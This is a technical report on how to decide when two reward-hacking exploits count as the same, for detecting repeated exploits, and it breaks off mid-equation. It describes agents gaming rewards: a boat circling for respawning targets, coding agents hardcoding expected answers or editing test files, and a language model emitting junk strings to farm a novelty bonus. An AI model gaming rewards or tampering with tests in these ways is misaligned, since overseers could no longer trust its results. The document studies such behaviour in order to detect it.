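# What counts as the same reward exploit in continuous and high-dimensional behaviour

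## Reward exploits and the failure of exact matching

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, other software turns its behaviour into a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent to collect more reward. Designers choose a reward because they expect an agent that scores highly to produce the result they want. This is often true, but sometimes an agent learns to collect the reward without producing the result. Researchers call this failure reward hacking, reward gaming or specification gaming.

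An agent that has learned such a shortcut tends to use it repeatedly, so one way to detect it is to look for repeated behaviour. But two uses of the same loophole may have no position, movement or line of code in common. A detector therefore needs a rule for when two pieces of behaviour are the same exploit before it can count repetitions.

### The boat race

The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. OpenAI had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which most people understand the goal to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, but not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

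The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its turns so that it arrived just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its average score was 20 percent higher than human players'.

This example illustrates most of the terms used here. A *state* is the situation at one moment, here the boat's position, speed and direction, and which targets are standing. An *action* is what the agent does next, such as steering left. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states, actions and rewards in one run; for a language model, it is the full transcript. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The *intended objective* is what the designers want (finish the race), and the *proxy reward* is what the software computes (points for targets). A *reward flaw* is a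 feature of the set-up that rewards behaviour the designers did not want.

The flaw can be outside the scoring formula. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) attributes the boat race to badly designed reward shaping, meaning extra rewards along the way that make a task easier to learn. It also describes a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but exploited a simulator bug to slide along the ground with its legs hooked together. In coding tasks, the weak point is often the *verifier*, meaning the tests, scripts or judge that turn an agent's output into a reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists rewriting tests among the ways agents tamper with their environment.

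### Formal definitions

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They start from a policy's *visit counts* F(s, a), the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The value of the policy is then a weighted sum over all pairs of states and actions:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

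Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, switching from π to π′ raises one reward and lowers the other. The paper's example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy reward counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2. If the proxy also counts the bedroom, no such reversal exists and the pair of rewards is unhackable.

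Unhackable proxies are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent may follow any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, an unhackable proxy is either constant or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. For a finite list of policies, they proved that other kinds of unhackable proxies always exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this second theorem by adding the condition that the visit counts of the listed policies must not all lie on one line.

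This definition applies to pairs of reward functions, so it cannot determine whether a single run involved hacking. Skalse and colleagues note that hackability is far from a guarantee that hacking will happen. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly argues that knowing a pair is hackable is not enough to determine whether the trained policy does good or harm.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) ties the definition of reward hacking more closely to actual behaviour. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the states and actions that some ordinary *base policy* visits, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulator, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive the way people do. An agent that optimised average speed blocked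 the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flowed freely while cars on the ramps stood still.

Even this leaves out some exploits. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) observes that true performance does not have to fall when an exploit raises the proxy without changing the quality of the work, or when the exploit has been present from the start of training.

All of these are yes-or-no definitions. None of them gives a test for whether two agents that both hack their reward are doing the same thing.

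### Flaw, exploit and exploit class

People usually use "the hack" to refer to several things that are worth separating here. The *flaw* in the boat race is that a target gives reward again each time it reappears. That flaw existed before OpenAI trained an agent on the game, and it would exist even if no agent had ever used it. An *exploit* is one particular run, or part of a run, that gains reward through a flaw, such as the agent's fortieth circle of the lagoon in one particular game. A *sameness rule* is a procedure for deciding whether two exploits count as the same, and an *exploit class* is a set of exploits that such a rule counts as the same.

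One flaw can allow many exploits, and one run can contain exploits of several flaws. A rule for deciding which exploits count as the same can therefore separate exploits that belong together (a false split) or group exploits that don't (a false merge).

Equal reward is not enough to establish that two runs are the same, as Wang and colleagues explain. An evaluator compresses many different behaviours into one score, and a flawed evaluator may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. A rule based on equal scores would then group the honest run with the dishonest one.

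The strictest rule is *exact matching*, which treats two stretches of behaviour as the same only if their states and actions, or their texts, are identical.

### Where exact matching works

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) recreates the boat race in a simplified form. The boat moves one cell at a time around a small square track with four arrow tiles. Entering an arrow tile in the clockwise direction earns 3 points, and every move subtracts 1. The designers measure actual performance as clockwise motion minus counter-clockwise motion, and the agent never sees this score.

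*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes a board with eight open cells around a central wall, where a boat earns 3 points for each arrow it crosses and loses 1 point for each move. The intended lap takes eight moves and crosses four arrows, for 12 − 8 = 4 points. The exploit is to step onto an arrow and back off again, which takes two moves and earns 3 − 2 = 1 point. Both earn half a point per move, so the proxy reward per move does not distinguish them, but the true return from moving back and forth stays at zero. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports that an agent trained on the proxy alone discovers the exploit by itself.

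Eight cells and four possible moves give only 32 combinations of state and action, so 32 counters are enough to record how often each one occurs. An episode lasts at most 100 steps, and in a 100-step episode at least one combination must occur four or more times, whatever the agent does.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on a text version of the board. In one episode, GPT-5-mini wandered at first, but after step 36 it only alternated between two cells. It continued even though its written reasoning at steps 39 and 40 described the oscillation. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed proper laps and had an average hidden score of 48.42, compared with 12.66 for GPT-5-mini. A program that compares each pair of moves with the previous pair would detect the two-cell loop within a few steps.

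Even on this board, a boat that races as intended also repeats itself exactly, every eight moves, so someone still has to decide which of the repeating patterns is the exploit. Exact matching also puts the back-and-forth loops at the four arrow tiles into four separate classes, although they all use the same flaw. Neither problem matters much here, since a person can write down all four loops in a minute.

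### Where it fails

Suppose the boat now moves on open water. Let X be its east–west position at some moment of one run, and Y its east–west position at the corresponding moment of another. Suppose also that waves, or randomness in the agent's choices, make X and Y independent, each with a probability density that never exceeds some number m. The chance that X and Y lie within a distance ε of each other is then at most 2εm. This bound shrinks to zero with ε, so the probability that the two positions are exactly equal is zero. Comparing every moment of a thousand runs with every other moment still gives a zero probability of an exact match, because a finite sum of zeros is zero.

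Computers round numbers, so two trajectories could in principle match exactly by chance, but this is very unlikely because the standard 64-bit format has about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ distinct values between 1 and 2 alone. The exception is a simulator without noise that starts from the same point each time, with an agent that never randomises. Every run then follows the same trajectory, though a small disturbance is enough to make the trajectories differ.

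Rounding much more coarsely is the obvious repair, but it becomes less practical as the number of measurements grows. Suppose each measurement is divided into ten bins, and two states count as identical if they fall into the same bins. For a boat with two measurements, this gives 10² = 100 cells, which is manageable. But most simulated bodies have more than two measurements. According to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* documentation, that simulated robot, a common benchmark, has 17 continuous measurements at every step and takes six continuous torques as its action. Ten bins for each of the measurements alone give 10¹⁷ cells. A recorder that logged a million steps per second would need more than 3,000 years to log each cell once. A running robot keeps to a small part of that space, so the number overstates the practical problem, but the robot may still enter most of the cells in that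 part only once.

Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016) faced the same problem in *#Exploration*. They wanted to give agents a bonus for reaching rarely visited states, which required counting visits. Counting works very well in small discrete problems, but the general view was that it could not work in high-dimensional ones, where most states occur only once. Tang and colleagues therefore merged similar states before counting them.

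The argument from continuous distributions does not apply to text, which is discrete, but exact matching still fails because the same meaning can be worded in so many ways. A passage with twenty positions at which the writer can choose between two synonyms has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 wordings with the same meaning. If an agent chose each wording with equal probability, the probability that two runs would match would be less than one in a million.

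A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even when it is set to choose its most probable word every time. Horace He tested this in 2025 in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. He sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to one model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different texts. The most common text appeared 78 times, so two completions drawn at random were identical less than 8 percent of the time. The first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words) were identical in every completion. At the 103rd, the completions diverged, with 992 placing Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

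The texts differed because the load on the server changed the order in which the hardware added numbers, which changed the rounding. With software that fixed the order, all 1,000 texts came out the same. Engineers can therefore remove this source of variation, but not the variation that comes from deliberate random sampling, which training relies on for exploration, or from giving the agent a slightly different task.

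### The test cases

This report tests every sameness rule on the same ten short cases, given below. The cases are invented, so they are not evidence of how often anything happens. They are useful because the flaw behind each one is known by construction, which is seldom true of real transcripts. Real collections are much larger. For example, EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit.

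The boat cases take place on open water, with continuous positions and a little noise. In the coding cases an agent writes a program, and a verifier runs a fixed set of tests on it.

| Case | What the agent does | What the case tests |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | Circles the lagoon clockwise, hitting targets as they reappear | The reference exploit for the boat |
| B2 | Does the same anticlockwise and more slowly | Whether direction and speed split one exploit into two |
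| B3 | Shuttles between two reappearing targets elsewhere on the map | Whether a rule can link exploits that differ in both place and shape |
| B4 | Makes one loop in the lagoon to avoid another boat, then finishes the race honestly | Whether a rule mistakes an innocent run for B1 |
| B5 | Shuttles across a finish line that pays at every crossing | Whether a rule confuses a second flaw with B3, which looks much the same |
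| C1 | Returns the expected test answers through a chain of if-statements | The reference exploit for code |
| C2 | Does the same with other variable names and another style | Whether surface wording splits one exploit into two |
| C3 | Looks up the expected answers in a data file | Whether a rule can link different code that does the same job |
| C4 | Edits the test file so that the tests pass | Whether a rule confuses a second flaw with C1, since both pass the tests without solving the task |
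| C5 | Uses a lookup table that the task legitimately asks for | Whether a rule mistakes honest code for C3 |

Sorting by flaw puts B1, B2 and B3 in one group, because all three rely on targets that give reward again when they reappear. C1, C2 and C3 form another group, because the verifier checks only fixed inputs whose answers the agent can store. B5 and C4 each stand alone, C4 because it depends on the agent's permission to change the tests. B4 and C5 are not exploits.

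This sorting is a stipulation, and parts of it are debatable. An engineer who removed the three lagoon targets would stop B1 and B2 but not B3, and could reasonably call B3 a separate problem. The line between an exploit and a legitimate surprise is also unclear, and Krakovna and colleagues admit they have no objective way to tell a clever unexpected solution from an undesirable one. B4 and C5 count as legitimate only because the case description makes clear what the designers wanted.

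This report applies each sameness rule to these ten cases, starting with exact matching. Exact matching separates B1 from B2 and B3, and C1 from C2 and C3. With ordinary noise, it even separates one run of B1 from the next. It correctly separates B4 from B1 and C5 from C3, but only because it groups nothing together. A detector built on it could record a boat's hundred circuits of the lagoon as a hundred unrelated events.

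## Similarity, equivalence and clusters

One improvement on exact matching is to count two circuits of the lagoon as the same if they differ by less than some threshold. This is enough to compare one pair of circuits, but a detector also has to sort exploits into classes and count them, and a threshold alone does not define those classes.

### Why closeness does not make classes

An *equivalence relation* is a relation that is reflexive (everything is related to itself), symmetric (if a is related to b, then b is related to a) and transitive (if a is related to b and b to c, then a is related to c). "Has the same birthday as" is an example. Any equivalence relation divides a collection into classes that do not overlap. Such a division is called a *partition*, and any partition also defines an equivalence relation, "is in the same class as".

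The relation "closer than a threshold" is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive. For example, three points might lie on a line at 0, 0.4 and 0.8, with a threshold of 0.5. The first matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first and third are 0.8 apart, so they do not match.

The mathematician Henri Poincaré described the same pattern in human perception. In *Science and Hypothesis* (1902), he cites experiments in which people could not tell a weight of 10 grammes from one of 11, or 11 from 12, but easily told 10 from 12. He wrote this as A = B, B = C, A < C. He argued that a better instrument does not help, because it only reveals new intermediate cases that are indistinguishable from their neighbours. Lowering a threshold does not solve the problem either. A threshold of 0.1 separates the three points above, but the problem returns with points at 0, 0.08 and 0.16.

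The boat cases give an example of such a chain. The honest run B4 has one loop of the lagoon before the finish. Further runs could have two loops, three, and so on up to a hundred, which is effectively B1. A threshold loose enough to group runs that differ by one loop would connect the honest run to the exploit in 99 steps.

Any rule that sorts the positions on a continuous line into more than one class must separate some pairs that are arbitrarily close together. Suppose a rule never separates two positions closer than some distance ε. Any two positions can be connected by a series of steps shorter than ε, and no step leaves the class, so the whole line is one class.

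Real exploits may still form clusters with gaps between them. If any two exploits of the same flaw lie within the threshold, and any two exploits of different flaws lie further apart than that, then threshold matching is transitive on those exploits, and each class contains all the exploits of one flaw. Whether such gaps exist depends on the exploits and on the distance measure used to compare them.

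### Similar in what respect?

Any distance measure depends on a choice of what to compare and how much each difference counts. Suppose we describe each boat run by two numbers: the distance in kilometres from the lagoon to the centre of the boat's path, and the boat's direction of turning (+1 for clockwise, −1 for anticlockwise, 0 for shuttling). B1 is then (0, 1) and B2 is (0, −1). If B3 takes place 3 kilometres away, it is (3, 0). The distance from B1 to B2 is 2 and the distance from B1 to B3 is about 3.2, so B2 is the closer match to B1. If we measure the same runs in units of ten kilometres, B3 becomes (0.3, 0) and its distance from B1 falls to about 1.04, which makes B3 the closer match.

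Nelson Goodman's *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) argues that any two things are alike in some way, so a statement that they are similar is incomplete until someone specifies how. Once someone has done so, the word "similar" adds nothing. For example, "B1 and B3 are similar in using reappearing targets" means only that both use reappearing targets.

Goodman shows that counting shared properties doesn't help. If every set of things counts as a property, any two things in a world of n things share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties. For the ten test cases this is 2⁸ = 256, so B1, a boat exploit, shares as many properties with C5, an honest lookup table, as it does with B2.

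One can object that "being either B1 or C5" is not a real property and that only important properties should count. Goodman replies that importance varies with context and interest. At an airport check-in, for example, a pilot compares bags by weight, while a passenger compares them by owner and destination. This variation damages the concept of similarity less than Goodman suggests, because psychologists have since built exact measures of similarity that take the relevant features and their weights as inputs. But someone still has to choose those features and weights, and for reward exploits that choice is most of the problem.

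Goodman also applies the argument to repeated behaviour. A person who has just swatted a fly and is told "Do that again" could reasonably ask whether to swat another fly or make the same movements. B3 involves nearly the same movements as B5 but uses a different flaw. It uses the same flaw as B1, through different movements.

### What clustering does to a chain

A clustering algorithm normally puts each item in a single group, so being in the same cluster is an equivalence relation even when the underlying similarity is not. In that case, the clusters cannot fit all the pairwise comparisons. Suppose the point 0 matches 0.4 and 0.4 matches 0.8, but 0 does not match 0.8. The algorithm must then either group 0 with 0.8 or separate a pair that matches.

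| Method | How it groups points | Result for 0, 0.4 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single linkage, threshold 0.5 | Merges two clusters if their closest members are within the threshold | One cluster |
| Complete linkage, threshold 0.5 | Merges two clusters if their most distant members are within the threshold | {0, 0.4} and {0.8}, or {0} and {0.4, 0.8} |
| k-means, k = 2 | Assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats | Either of the same two divisions, depending on the starting centres |
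| Density-based (DBSCAN), radius 0.5 | Grows clusters from points with at least m points within the radius, counting themselves, and labels the leftovers noise | One cluster if m is 3 or less, all noise if m is 4 |
| Fixed grid, cell width 0.5 | Groups points that fall in the same cell | {0, 0.4} and {0.8} if a cell starts at 0, three separate points if one starts at 0.25 |

Single linkage puts any two items connected by a chain of matches in the same cluster. Stanford NLP's *Single-link and complete-link clustering* calls the result *chaining*. A cluster can stretch a long way because the method measures the distance between two clusters only at their closest points. A hundred points spaced 0.4 apart in a line form one cluster whose ends are 39.6 apart. If all the intermediate boat runs occurred, single linkage would put B4 in the same class as B1.

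Complete linkage prevents this because no two members of a cluster may be further apart than the threshold. It still has to cut the chain somewhere, though, and here the two possible cuts are equally good, so the result depends on something arbitrary, such as the order of the data. It is also sensitive to outliers. In one of Stanford NLP's examples, a single stray document causes the method to split four others that belong together.

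Every pair in a cluster can match even if no single feature is common to all its members. Goodman's example is three discs, one red and blue, one blue and yellow, and one yellow and red. Each pair shares a colour, but no colour appears on all three. The same can happen with three runs that each exploit two flaws.

K-means requires someone to choose k, the number of clusters, in advance. For a detector, k is the number of different exploits, which is one of the things it is supposed to determine. The result also depends on the starting centres, and Schütze and Krisnawati warn in *Hierarchical clustering* that picking them at random can easily give a poor one.

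Density-based methods handle some chains better than single linkage does. Suppose a thin trail of runs connects many runs like B1 to many honest finishes. Single linkage merges them all. A density-based method with a high enough m labels the trail as noise and keeps the two large groups apart. But it would also label an exploit as noise if an agent had used it only once or twice.

A fixed grid needs the least computation of any method, since it assigns each point to a cell without comparing it to other points. However, it can separate points that lie close together on either side of a cell boundary while grouping points that are farther apart. With cells of width 0.5 starting at 0, the points 0.49 and 0.51 fall into different cells, while 0 and 0.49 share one. Nearby points are more likely to be separated when there are more dimensions. If two states of the Half Cheetah robot differ by a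 tenth of a cell width in each of its 17 measurements, and the grid is placed at random, the probability that both fall in the same cell is 0.9¹⁷, or about 17 percent.

A detector could count, for each run, how many earlier runs lie within the threshold, without partitioning runs into classes. However, this would not give a definite number of different exploits the agent has found.

### Measuring the errors

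If we know which flaw each exploit uses, we can count false merges and false splits pair by pair. Putting a run that uses no exploit in a cluster of exploits also counts as a false merge.

*Grain* is how finely a rule divides exploits. One partition is finer than another if each of its classes fits inside a class of the other. Merging classes to make a partition coarser can only add false merges and remove false splits, so either kind of error is easy to eliminate by accepting more of the other. Clusterings therefore usually get two scores, one for each kind of error.

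*Purity* is the share of items that use the most common flaw in their cluster. *Inverse purity* is the share of items that are in the cluster containing the most items with their flaw. *Pairwise precision* is the share of same-cluster pairs that use the same flaw, and *pairwise recall* is the share of same-flaw pairs that are in the same cluster.

Suppose an algorithm sorts six exploits of flaw A and four of flaw B into two clusters, one with five As and one B, and the other with one A and three Bs.

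- Purity is (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8.
- Inverse purity is also (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8, because the largest groups of As and Bs contain five and three.
- The clusters have six and four members, which makes 15 + 6 = 21 same-cluster pairs. Of these, 10 pairs of As and 3 pairs of Bs are correct, so precision is 13/21, or about 0.62.
- The flaws also have six and four exploits, which makes 21 same-flaw pairs, so recall is 13/21 too.

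If the algorithm instead puts every exploit in its own cluster, purity rises to 1, while inverse purity falls to (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2. A single cluster of all ten has an inverse purity of 1 and a purity of 0.6.

The choice of score can change how good a clustering looks. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering* gives a 17-item example where purity is 0.71 but pairwise precision is 0.5. Pairwise scores also give much more weight to large classes, since a flaw with 100 exploits contributes 4,950 pairs and one with 10 contributes 45. If six of a flaw's ten exploits are in one cluster, inverse purity is the same whether the other four are together or scattered.

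These scores give a baseline for the ten test cases. Exact matching puts each case in its own group. If we count each of the two honest runs as its own class, there are six true classes, so exact matching has a purity of 1 and an inverse purity of 0.6. Its pairwise recall is zero because it groups none of the six pairs that share a flaw.

### A test on program crashes

Software engineers have a similar problem when they try to group crashes by the bug that caused them. *Fuzzing* means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see which ones make it crash, and it can produce thousands of crashes from a handful of bugs. *GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2026) grouped crashes using language-model embeddings. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that the distance between two lists can stand for the difference between the texts.

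For each crash, GPTrace uses the stack trace (the list of functions that were running when the program crashed), a version of the trace without the functions' arguments, and a report from a tool that detects memory errors. An OpenAI model turns each of these into an embedding, which GPTrace shortens from 3,072 numbers to 64. GPTrace then scales the three embeddings to equal length, adds them and scales the sum to length 1.

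GPTrace then clusters the results with a variant of HDBSCAN, a density-based method that examines many distance thresholds and favours clusters that persist across them. It tries a range of settings, keeps those that give dense, well-separated and persistent clusters, and then chooses the one that gives the fewest clusters. Herter and colleagues chose this tie-break because extra clusters take up engineers' time, while a bug hidden in another bug's cluster will probably turn up again in a later round of fuzzing.

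In a test on about 327,000 crashes from 14 programs with 50 known bugs, GPTrace produced 75 clusters. Average purity was 98 percent and average inverse purity was 94 percent.

They also tested Crashwalk, which groups crashes only if their stack traces are identical. This is exact matching applied to crashes and, as expected, it splits crashes caused by the same bug into separate clusters. Its purity was also 98 percent, but its inverse purity was 69 percent and it produced 1,213 clusters. For one program with a single bug, it produced 99 clusters.

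GPTrace splits bugs slightly more often than it merges them. On average, a bug's crashes were spread over 0.8 more clusters than needed, and a bug shared a cluster with 0.7 other bugs. These figures are much closer to each other than the purity scores suggest, because purity is calculated over crashes and these figures over bugs. One crash in the wrong cluster barely affects purity, but it is enough to make two bugs share a cluster.

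More than half of the 25 surplus clusters came from one program, xmllint, where GPTrace produced 22 clusters for eight bugs. Purity there was 83 percent, only slightly higher than the 78 or 79 percent scored by three variants of the method that ended up putting almost every crash in a single cluster. Those variants also scored higher on the F-measure, which combines precision and recall, with 74 percent against 68, even though an engineer can't use a single cluster to tell which crashes belong to which bug.

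The results depended on both the clustering algorithm and the embedding. With k-means, purity and inverse purity both averaged 93 percent, but the algorithm split the crashes from one program's only bug into 20 clusters and grouped another program's six bugs into two. With two other embedding models, the xmllint crashes formed a single cluster. Herter and colleagues explain that many of these crashes follow long, nearly identical paths through the code even when they come from different bugs.

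Similar stack traces can also come from different bugs. Al Mamun, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation*, show two crash reports that shared the same error, the same first line and 27 further consecutive lines, but that developers had assigned to different bugs. Another pair shared only four lines and came from the same bug. A threshold on the number of shared lines would have to be four or lower to group the second pair, which would also merge the first.

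### The missing answer key

All of these scores require a *ground truth*, an independent record of which items belong together. Even for crashes, this record had to be cleaned up. Herter and colleagues started with the 61 bug labels in the benchmark behind the GPTrace test. They merged labels that earlier researchers had traced to the same cause, removed one that only repeated inputs listed under other labels, and dropped four whose crashes they could not reproduce, which left 50.

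Reward exploits are harder to label than crashes. A crash is obvious, and a patch can help confirm which crashes share a bug. A successful exploit ends in a high reward, as good work does, so a reviewer first has to decide whether the run was an exploit at all. The reviewer then has to identify the flaw, which may not have been described before. A run that exploits several flaws needs more than one label.

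One can measure whether clusters are compact and well separated without labels. But as Stanford NLP points out, good scores on these measures do not necessarily make a clustering useful. An embedding that mostly captured programming style could produce very clear clusters but group C2, an exploit, with C5, an honest program, because the same agent wrote both in the same style.

Another option is to plant known flaws in an environment, as EleutherAI did, so that the labels come from how the environment was built. But a rule that separates planted flaws may do worse on flaws that nobody designed, particularly if the planted ones are unusually distinct.

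A rule's score also depends on how finely the labels divide the cases. Suppose a rule puts B1 and B2 in one cluster and B3 in another. If the labels count all three as one flaw, the rule has an inverse purity of 2/3 on these cases and finds only one of the three matching pairs. The same clusters match perfectly if an engineer labels B3 as a separate problem.

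## Same states: embeddings and learned distances

A slightly looser rule than exact matching counts two exploits as the same if they gain reward in nearby states. Under this rule, every circuit of the lagoon is the same exploit, because the boat collects its points near the same three targets each time.

The rule needs a measure of closeness. Many such measures come from research on exploration bonuses, where designers have to decide when a state counts as already visited.

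### Giving a continuous state an identity

The simplest method is to divide the states into cells. Go-Explore, the exploration algorithm in *First return, then explore* (2020), maps every state to a low-dimensional cell and keeps an archive of the cells it has reached. For video games, it makes a cell by shrinking the screenshot and removing the colour. Someone has to tune the width, height and number of brightness levels for each game. According to *Time-Myopic Go-Explore* (2023), if the cells are too coarse, two different situations get the same cell, which can cut the agent off from a whole part of the game, and if they are too fine, the archive overflows.

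Tang and colleagues used a *hash function*, which turns a state into a short code, and then counted codes. Their main one, SimHash, multiplies the state's measurements by a random matrix A with k rows and keeps only the signs of the results:

φ(s) = sgn(A · g(s))

Here g is an optional preprocessing step. Each row of A defines a random plane through the origin, and one bit of the code records which side of that plane the state is on. If the angle between two states is θ degrees, they agree on one bit with probability 1 − θ/180, and on all k bits with probability (1 − θ/180)ᵏ. Using more bits therefore makes similar states more likely to get different codes. For states one degree apart, the probability of agreeing on all bits is 84 percent with the 32 bits that Tang and colleagues used for simulated robots, and 24 percent with the 256 bits they used for raw Atari screenshots.

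SimHash compares only angles. If the input is a boat's raw coordinates, a boat 1 kilometre north-east of the map's origin always gets the same code as a boat 10 kilometres north-east of it.

Preprocessing also affects the results. Tang and colleagues tried SimHash on raw pixels and on a summary of the average colour in each square of the screen. Using the summary instead of raw pixels raised the agent's average score from 0 to 238 in the game Montezuma's Revenge, but lowered it from 2,897 to 1,201 in Solaris. They also trained a neural network to produce the codes, but the network kept learning during the experiment, so the code for a given state could change. A detector with this problem might give the same exploit different codes early and late in training.

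*Pseudo-counts* avoid cells altogether. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, start with a density model, which estimates how probable each state is, given the states so far. Let ρ be the probability of a state before the agent visits it, and ρ′ the model's new estimate after one visit. If the model were simply counting, these would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1), for a state with N visits out of n. Solving the two equations for N gives

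N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

For example, if one visit raises the model's probability for a state from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count is 0.02 × 0.97 / 0.01 = 1.94, so the state counts as having been visited about twice before. A state the agent has never visited can also have a positive pseudo-count if the agent has visited similar states.

Bellemare and colleagues tested pseudo-counts on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The cars are in different places at each crossing, so the screen seldom repeats. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew roughly in line with the true count. It also rose slightly while the chicken only waited at the start, because the two situations look partly alike. In a detector, ordinary behaviour would therefore slowly make a similar-looking exploit seem familiar. Pseudo-counts also measure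 only how familiar a state is and don't assign it to a class.

What counts as a repeat can depend on how much of the scene the method includes. In *Cyclophobic Reinforcement Learning*, Wagner, Arndt and colleagues (2023) penalise an agent for repeating a state and action. They check for repeats in five views of a grid world, from nine by nine squares down to two by one. Every repeat in a larger view is also a repeat in the smaller ones, but not the other way round. For example, walking into two different walls is a repeat in the smallest view, which contains only what is directly in front of the agent.

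The result for the boats would change if the state contained only the water just ahead of the boat. B1, B2 and B3 would all gain their reward in the same state, "target ahead", while B5 would gain it at "finish line ahead". This groups the four exploits correctly, but a boat that hits a target while racing the course as intended would also gain reward in the same state as B1.

### Counting states in text

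Researchers usually define a language model's state as the whole text so far. This text grows with every token, so no state occurs twice in one answer. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, therefore keep only the last ten tokens and count the different ten-token sequences in a piece of reasoning.

They also tried lengths of six and 15 tokens. At six, the count often flagged repeated formatting commands as redundant. At 15, the reasoning could repeat itself in meaning and still consist almost entirely of new sequences. They chose ten, partly by inspecting examples, as a compromise between false merges and false splits.

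When they rewarded a model directly for the number of different sequences, the count rose sharply at first. The model then began producing random strings of characters and irrelevant mathematical symbols, and its accuracy fell. This was itself a reward hack, which worked because the sameness rule treated any unfamiliar string as a new state of reasoning. Their final method instead rewards longer attempts on problems the model gets wrong and penalises sequences that occur too often. A limit of ten occurrences raised accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 22.2 to 24.5 percent, but a limit of six lowered it to 21.5 percent, possibly because sound mathematical reasoning has to repeat some phrases.

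Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, use a learned embedding instead of the tokens. A second copy of the language model reads the text and produces a vector at each token. For every visit to a state, the method draws a list of random coin flips, each +1 or −1, and trains a small network to predict the list from the vector. Because the flips are random, the network's best prediction for a state with n visits is the average of the n lists. The expected square of an average of n coin flips is 1/n, so the method can estimate the count from the size of the output. States with similar vectors get similar outputs and so partly share a count.

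The states this method scored as most novel included new lines of reasoning, but also Python code and specialised mathematical terms. Zhang and colleagues had to filter out code blocks, meaningless repetition and rare characters that the model produced only because they earned the bonus.

### Bisimulation metrics

A *bisimulation metric* compares states by the rewards that can follow from them, whereas the distances so far compare what states look like. Two states are *bisimilar* if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each class of bisimilar states. This equivalence relation is very strict, since a tiny difference in one probability is enough to stop two states from being bisimilar.

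Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper that first appeared in 2004, turned the relation into a distance. In the form that Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, give, it is

d(s, s′) = maxₐ ( |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + γ · W(P(s, a), P(s′, a)) ).

The first term is the difference in immediate reward when the agent takes action a in each state. P(s, a) is the probability distribution over the next state, and W is the distance between two such distributions. W is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must be moved between states to turn one distribution into the other. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later differences.

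The equation can be solved even though the distance d appears on both sides. One starts by setting every distance to zero, then calculates the right-hand side, puts the results back in and repeats. Each round shrinks the remaining error to at most γ times its previous size, so the process converges on a single solution. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) extended the idea to continuous states, such as the position of a boat.

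If two states are a distance d apart, the best returns an agent can get from them differ by at most d. A designer can therefore simplify a large problem by merging nearby states, with a known limit on the resulting error in returns.

The original metric compares the same action in both states, which is awkward for B1 and B2 because steering right keeps a clockwise boat on its circle but takes an anticlockwise boat off it. A later version, the *lax* bisimulation metric, allows a different action in each state. Zurek and colleagues describe it as a game in which a challenger picks one of the two states and an action, trying to expose a difference in reward. A matcher then picks the most similar action in the other state and decides how to pair the possible next states. The distance is the total difference the challenger can force. In a symmetrical lagoon, the matcher can answer every right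 turn with a left turn, so mirror-image positions in B1 and B2 can be very close.

### What happens when the reward is wrong

Bisimulation metrics have a serious problem as a test for reward exploits: they use the reward, and the reward may be flawed.

Consider two *absorbing* states, meaning states that the agent never leaves. In one, the agent is exploiting a flaw. In the other, it is doing honest work. Both pay a proxy reward of 1 per step, and γ is 0.9. Each state leads only to itself, so the next pair of states is always the same pair, and the distance between the next-state distributions is d again. The equation becomes

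d = |1 − 1| + 0.9d = 0.9d,

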